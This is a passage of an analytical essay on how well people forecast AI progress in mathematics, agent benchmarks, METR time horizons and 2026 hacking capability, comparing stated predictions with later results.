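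Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods across the tournament's 38 resolved questions: extending the current trend and assuming that nothing would change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend either. This does not mean that a trend line would have predicted the MATH scores. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

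### The olympiad bet

Forecasts of an olympiad gold go back further, and one of them included an argument about trends. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students, each worth seven points. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, records his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

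In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced language models that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. Both men had thought gold unlikely, with Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Under the scoring they had discussed, Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. After a one-bit gain, someone who had trusted both equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. A commenter thought this was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question.

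The bet grew out of a wider dispute. Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, while Yudkowsky objected that people often identify the relevant trend only afterwards. On the question they bet on, Christiano said in advance that there was almost "no trend to extrapolate". Then, in April 2024, a specialised system solved 27 out of 30 olympiad geometry problems. That summer, Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six olympiad problems, and AI reached the gold-medal standard a year later. Someone looking back from 2025 could see a trend in these results, but none of them existed when the two men made their forecasts.

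The olympiad's format gave forecasters more to work with. Christiano's estimate began below 4% and, according to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, rose after he looked at real problems and medal cut-offs. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, sorted the olympiad's problems by type. The commenter thought existing algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems once someone had translated the text, which would be worth 14 points in a year with two of them. An AI would probably also be able to solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. Gold might then require only a medium-difficulty problem in algebra or number theory. In a favourable year such as 2015, a program might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem.

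This forecast broke the task into parts in advance and combined them using the olympiad's own points system. It correctly treated gold as achievable without the hardest problem, since the 2025 systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. But the commenter had imagined programs with dedicated solvers for particular types of problem, whereas OpenAI's model worked without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that it did not rely on "narrow, task-specific methodology". The breakdown helped more with understanding what a gold medal required than with predicting how an AI would win one.

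The medal may have been less of a jump than it seemed. Before the 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that some results would attract attention without showing anything new, because AI systems could already solve many olympiad problems. Afterwards, in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), it argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If that is right, the same models could have missed gold in a year with one fewer easy problem. Epoch AI gave this explanation after the result, but it is more credible because the group had said beforehand which kinds of result would matter.

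### FrontierMath and famous open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains much harder problems, whose answers its creators know but have not published. The writer Benjamin Todd forecast its scores in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most participants' forecasts. The highest score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A separate survey by AI Digest was more accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025.

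Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. In December 2024, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. The median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and six were still open at the time of the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

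In the survey's previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment website from scratch by 2028, so general pessimism about AI cannot fully explain the survey answer. Researchers evidently thought solving a famous open problem would require something that ordinary technical work did not.

Todd's expert panel was less pessimistic, although its question was easier to satisfy because AI needed only to have "substantially assisted" in solving a Millennium problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher. Todd, who had been bolder than most about FrontierMath, gave a famous solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.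 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few people to predict such results, in July 2025, but with so many people making predictions, one success is weak evidence about his method.

The next surprise came after the Navier–Stokes problem had been solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner the night before at which someone asked whether such a proof was still several years away. He replied that no one should be sure of such things any more. One week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

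Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) suggests that hindsight sets in quickly after such results. It mocks people who respond to each new feat by saying that of course AI can do it and nobody ever denied it, when they themselves had. This is a caricature and not a measurement, but for mathematics, the forecasts above show that many well-informed people did think these results were far away.

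### Known answers and new insights

Todd gives two reasons for the 7%. Models mastered FrontierMath much sooner than Todd expected, and Todd thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Todd separated these two abilities in advance, and doing so made the forecast worse.

The distinction between open problems and those with known answers still seems sound. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that these solutions covered 372 of about 4,000 problems given to the model, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, and 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. The best FrontierMath score a month earlier was 94%. The two sets of problems differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but it was clearly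 much easier for models to reach answers that people already knew.

Todd's mistake was to expect this gap to delay the first famous solution for longer than it did. A model can be bad at open problems on average and still solve one of them, particularly if its developer can afford to try many. For n problems, each with an independent chance q of being solved:

chance of solving at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

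A 7% chance of solving at least one of the six open Millennium problems means about 1.2% for each, if the chances are equal and independent. If the chance for each were 5%, the total would be 26%. The chances are not really independent, because a model that can solve one problem is more likely to be able to solve another, and this makes the total smaller. Unlike a sum, which needs every digit to be right, the first famous solution needs only one success, so it can come while the typical success rate is still low.

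Todd also had no good way to measure the second ability. FrontierMath measured the first, but a score on problems with known answers doesn't show how far a model is from solving open ones. Epoch AI has since built a test that comes closer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, which models must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Trends on such a test might have been useful in 2025, although every model would probably have scored close to zero.

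"New insight" may also have been the wrong name for what models needed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common. He called the solutions deeply creative. If some new insights consist of using a known technique where nobody had thought to try it, they depend heavily on broad knowledge, which models already had in 2025. But Sauer's comment concerns only two of the 372 results, and other solutions may have required something else.

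The mathematician Daniel Litt lost a bet for a related reason. In March 2025, Litt offered three-to-one odds, $750 against $250, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The bet made sense only if AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. Litt conceded early, in August 2026. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper, but Litt expected the condition to be met very soon. By then the blog Planned Obsolescence had also abandoned its January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, although its review, *Hurtling through 2026*, calls the case more ambiguous than it first seemed.

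In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), Litt says that models in 2025 had more knowledge than any mathematician but seemed to lack some necessary abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than Litt had expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' strengths could make up for the lack of them. Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but says that the models' best work so far covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

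This is a serious problem for forecasts based on component skills. The obvious way to list the skills a task requires is to look at how people do it, but that list can be wrong for models even when it is accurate for people. A forecaster who waits for the last skill on the list will then expect the jump too late. The proposal that GPT-3 needed to read text in both directions to do well on Word in Context failed in the same way.

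### Reading low scores on a log scale

Todd also mentions a simpler mistake, which was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic curve, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says that correcting this and one other mistake by the end of 2025 made later forecasts more accurate.

The first part of this claim can be checked against a standard formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability:

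score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α × (C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. Equal gains in capability produce equal increases in x.

| Change in score | Increase in x |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 40% to 80% | 1.79 |

Todd's correction is therefore about right for low scores. It fails for higher ones, since going from 40% to 80% takes two and a half times as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. A score above 50% cannot double, so a forecaster has to use the whole S-curve.

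FrontierMath provides a rough test of whether this would have helped. At the end of 2025, the record was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives two possible starting points for that year, either 2% or 24% if we include the result OpenAI had announced for its o3 model. The table shows the score that each starting point implies for September 2026 if progress had continued at its 2025 pace.

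| Method | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points each month | 70% | 53% |
| Add the same amount to x each month | 91% | 55% |

The actual figure was 94%. The S-curve forecasts this very well from the first starting point but poorly from the second, where it hardly differs from a straight line. In this case, judging the recent pace correctly mattered more than choosing the right curve. This is only a backtest, and anyone who runs it now knows which starting point works.

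Todd's other mistake was about the pace of progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Because Todd corrected both mistakes at about the same time, better forecasts afterwards would not show which correction had helped. Todd says in one sentence that the later forecasts were better, but does not compare errors before and after.

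Todd's scored forecasts for the panel fit the explanation. Both clear misses were benchmark scores, one on FrontierMath and the other on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. The other three forecasts fell within Todd's intervals and concerned quantities such as company revenue, where the mistake about percentage scores would not apply in the same way. But there were only five forecasts, and Todd found the explanation after seeing which ones had failed.

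### The four questions

Several people named component skills or improvements before the results came in. Steinhardt listed possible improvements, the olympiad commenter listed types of problem, and Todd separated known answers from new insights. Testers could measure models' performance on school subjects and olympiad geometry but had no comparable measure of insight. Litt had a sense of what models lacked but didn't write it down as a list, and some of it described mathematicians better than models.

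Only MMLU and the olympiad had scoring that supplied a rule for combining component skills into an overall result. For MATH, Steinhardt added up estimated gains and allowed for some not happening, which left plenty of room for judgement. No one had a rule for combining skills into a solution to an open problem.

Almost every forecast could have been proved wrong, and most were, usually because they predicted too little progress. Steinhardt's list was part of one of the best forecasts, made a year ahead for a test on which models already scored 50%, but extending the trend and guessing at a slowdown gave the same median. The worst errors were about open problems, where there was no useful score to extrapolate and the one forecaster who explicitly split the task into abilities became more cautious than the median expert as a result.

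## Agent benchmarks in 2025 and the length of tasks agents can finish

Forecasters had several scores to extrapolate for AI agents, whereas they had no useful one for open mathematical problems. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands on a computer and reading the results. Around the start of 2025, two groups predicted agents' end-of-year scores on the same benchmarks. One used a formula, and the other surveyed 421 people.

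Both covered three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems that people reported in Python software. Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Its scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of the code the agent starts with and 1 is that of a human expert.

### From release date to benchmark score

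Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published the formula in February 2025. It has two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b)))

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The researchers fitted c and d to the best models available at each date, and a and b to every model with both a rating and a benchmark score. For RE-Bench, they multiplied the S-curve by 1.67, their estimate of the highest possible score.

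Substituting the first line into the second gives an S-curve that depends only on the release date. The rating is useful because it lets the forecast include data from models that nobody has run on the benchmark. But it measures general quality rather than a component skill, and the formula contains no information about hacking or programming except two constants fitted to earlier scores.

In a backtest on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks, the two-step formula had a typical error of 9.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

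Results also depend on tuning, the work of improving an agent's tools and instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, and 62.2% with the best public agent using the same model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and well-tuned agents. For January 2026, they forecast that simple agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and that well-tuned agents would score 87% and 66%. RE-Bench had no public scores from well-tuned agents, so they made only one forecast for it and assumed little tuning.

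The table compares their higher forecasts with the survey by the website AI Digest. The survey also covered OSWorld, a set of 361 everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Formula | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
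| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (little tuning) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |

The formula was slightly closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified, where both were too high, and on Cybench, where both were too low. The survey did much better on RE-Bench, but that result covers only five of the seven problems, and the comparison is unfair to the formula because of the assumption about tuning. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low and that their method did not allow for the new models that reason at length before answering.

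The formula also predicted that agents would match the human expert on RE-Bench in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched the expert in 2025, a year earlier than the central estimate but inside the interval. An interval of almost eight years was reasonable given how little data there was, but few results could have contradicted it.

### The reasons forecasters gave

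A few dozen people explained their survey answers, and Epoch AI looked for patterns in what they wrote. On Cybench, some argued the tasks were very hard but didn't extend the past trend or say how the difficulty translated into a percentage. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny.

The median forecast implied that agents' score would rise from 35% to 62%, but it rose to 82%. On the S-curve scale used earlier for FrontierMath, the actual rise was nearly twice as large as the forecast one. Competition tasks are hard for people, but an agent's score can't be worked out from that. The existing score was better evidence because it showed that agents could already solve about a third of the tasks.

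Apparent difficulty cannot explain the whole miss. The formula extends the trend without accounting for how hard a task looks, and it still predicted only 66%. Using it would have reduced the 20-point miss by about four points. Pimpale and colleagues mention that people had put much less effort into tuning agents for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified, so past Cybench scores may have understated what the models could do.

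Staff at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, did especially well on Cybench compared with other participants. But the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists SWE-bench Verified as one staff member's worst question and RE-Bench as the worst for two others, and all three had expected too much progress. Their success on Cybench may owe more to expecting fast progress in general than to understanding hacking.

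OSWorld is a clearer case of reasoning from component skills. People with low forecasts tended to think its tasks required skill with images, which language models often lacked. People with high forecasts saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that effort would solve. Epoch AI points out that an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, although few people probably knew this at the time. Those with low forecasts had named a component skill and correctly judged that models were weak at it, but the tasks required less of it than they thought. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

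Forecasters argued that SWE-bench Verified's tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were working hard to improve their scores, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the result was not closer to 90%. In its own tests, the models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

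The combination rule also mattered for another question in the survey. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualified for the high rating if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters doubted that models could do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they were wrong about the second, which was enough for the higher rating.

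The individual forecasters were not badly overconfident. For those who gave 80% intervals, the intervals contained the result 87% of the time on both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 70% of the time on Cybench.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score becomes uninformative as it approaches 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and created RE-Bench, instead measures the length of tasks agents can complete. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

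METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and fits this curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs to finish the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Both horizons measure task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

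In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Agents would then fail more often at long tasks simply because those tasks offer more chances to fail. This would explain why an agent can complete an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour task made of two eight-hour tasks in a row.

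Suppose a task has N steps, the agent completes each with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the rule is the same as p^L for whole sums:

chance of finishing = p^N

Setting this to one half gives the number of steps that the agent completes half the time:

N = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Chance of completing one step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
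|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

If an agent's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its success rate on a 300-step task rises from 5% to 74%, while its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

Ord did not have data on single steps and used minutes of human working time instead. GPT-5's 50% horizon implies a success rate of about 99.5% per minute, but, as with arithmetic, dividing a score into equal factors is not evidence that those factors exist.

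The proposal makes testable predictions because it links success rates at different task lengths. Doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 70% becomes 49%. For every agent, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)).

### Tests of the proposal

Ord found that this one-constant curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own two-constant curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. The proposal also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, but so does any curve that keeps its shape as agents improve.

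GPT-5 was close to an advance test of Ord's rule, since OpenAI released it about three months after Ord's paper. Based on GPT-5's 50% horizon, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. The original METR paper had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the ratio under Ord's rule is about three. Some of the gap may come from measurement, because errors in the human times probably make 80% horizons look too short, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

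Hamilton (2026) tested the proposal with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord proposed. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the agent gets through more of the task. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

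In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard rate. The difference is large for work that requires high reliability. With a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time. With k at 0.6, the tasks would have to take only about half a minute for the agent to be that reliable. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others, so the data cannot show which curve is right, although the two give very different 99% horizons.

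### Differences between tasks

Averaging across tasks can also make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time when it is constant within each task, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten hours on half its tasks, which are easy, and one hour on the other half, which are hard.

| Length of task | Average success rate | Rate predicted by squaring the one-hour result repeatedly |
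|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 7% |

The average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. This happens because easy tasks account for a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that tasks of similar length can differ widely in how hard they are for an agent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

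Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. If β in METR's curve is 1 or less, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks whose failure rates rise as they go on. Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these possibilities, but only with further assumptions. Zhao cites an anonymous study that used METR's repeated attempts this way and concluded that failure rates rise.

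The data even fit an explanation that doesn't involve steps. The blog post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess. In its simplest form, the success rate is h/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. This fits the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 results better than Ord's rule does. A success rate that falls with task length is therefore weak evidence that agents fail because longer tasks have more steps.

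The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

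### The same steps inside a longer task

Testing the step explanation directly requires tasks with checkable steps. Zhao gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a starting number and lists of numbers to multiply and add in turn. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model attempted 100 tasks at each length, eight times each.

In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. It got all 48 steps right about 50 percentage points less often than the square of its success rate on the first 24 steps would predict. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at step 48.

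Zhao traced much of the effect to the longer lists in the prompt. These are artificial tasks for small models, and METR's tasks may behave differently. But the experiments show a problem with any forecast that measures a component skill by itself. A forecaster who measured a high p on short chains and raised it to the 48th power would have been far too optimistic.

METR also avoids tasks that people could easily split into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand. The assumption that steps are independent is least plausible for this kind of work.

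The relation between length and difficulty may change for very long projects. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging task, but routinely divide a month-long project among colleagues. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might then be able to manage projects of any size by handing out the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it works even partly, the relation will change at the task lengths to which forecasters most want to extend it.

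### Forecasts of the horizon

If an agent's failure rate is constant, its success on short tasks can be used to predict its success on long ones, but not how fast agents will improve. Ord added the seven-month doubling time and concluded that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The 50% horizon passed three hours between August and December 2025, and the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. The delay was at most about eight months, shorter than Ord predicted largely because horizons had begun to double much faster.

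When Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, the best 80% horizon was GPT-5's 25 minutes. According to Todd, most panel members expected it to reach three hours only by the end of 2026, while Todd's own forecast for that date was six hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 210 days over the long run and doubled about every 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon grew from 25 minutes at the slower rate, it would reach a little over two hours by the end of 2026, and at the faster rate it would reach almost six. The panel's typical forecast was between the two. To reach three hours by April, the horizon had to double about every three months, faster than either trend.

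The misses went in both directions. In the same post, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's actual figure.

In January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the best model would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the figure would be above 15 hours and an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra predicted more in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

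Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January forecast was too low and the March forecast will probably turn out too high. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used a general capability score to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before METR had tested it. This method resembles Pimpale and colleagues' second step, but it requires scores from the new model, so it can give little warning. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a much longer horizon would have been hard to distinguish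 from the one Donahue predicted.

The measured doubling time is more trustworthy than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

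METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models did less well on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast in hours of human work cannot be applied to such tasks without a way to measure judgement.

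### The four questions

Pimpale and colleagues' formula named no component skills, and Ord defined his steps only by the human time they took. Some survey participants named skill with images, but it mattered less for OSWorld than they thought. Cybench came closer to a usable decomposition because its creators had divided the tasks into subtasks on which testers could score existing models. The official result did not count these subtasks, and neither Pimpale and colleagues nor the survey participants whose answers Epoch AI described used them to make a forecast.

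The constant failure rate was a rule for combining steps that was fixed in advance, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was much shorter than the rule predicted. Nobody had measured the failure rate of real steps in METR's tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap came from the steps themselves, the assumption that they are independent, or the use of human time to measure task length.

The benchmark and horizon forecasts were testable, and several were wrong. On the two benchmarks that allow a fair comparison, a formula that didn't use information about the required skills was slightly more accurate than the median forecast of several hundred people who could consider those skills. Todd's six-hour figure for the 80% horizon was close to what the 2025 pace implied, and a forecaster could have reached it without dividing the tasks into parts.

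## The 2026 jump in hacking ability

Forecasts for the hacking benchmark Cybench were too low in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release. It first gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

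Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also tested how often its models could build a working attack on the Firefox browser. According to mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

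A less demanding test showed a much smaller change. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A working attack usually takes more than a crash, because the attacker also has to control what the program does next.

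If the two models made about the same number of attempts on Firefox, their success rates differ by a factor of 90. Assuming that Firefox resembles CyberGym, improvement at causing crashes would explain a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of about 70 for everything after the crash. This decomposition is rough and post hoc, but it suggests that someone who tracked only crashes would have seen steady progress and missed the jump.

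### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had treated together. An attacker needs both the ability to find a weakness in software and the ability to exploit a known weakness, which means using it to make the software do something it should not.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test that skill, into a single index. The best scores since early 2025 had followed a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview scored well above it, at a level the trend would have reached about seven months later (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks after the announcement, was about three months ahead of the trend (interval: 1 to 5 months).

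Nobody could have drawn this graph in March, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These appeared only after people had begun comparing the model with GPT-5.5 on older tests. Both models scored close to the maximum on those tests, so some people concluded they were equally good. Others compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

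How surprising the jump was also depends on what a forecaster extrapolates. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview did not break the trend once we allow for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. On this view, the unexpected event was the increase in model size, which a forecast based only on release dates would have missed.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large increase in searching could have produced the same rise without any increase in skill. Epoch AI's counterexample is curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw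 in it, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

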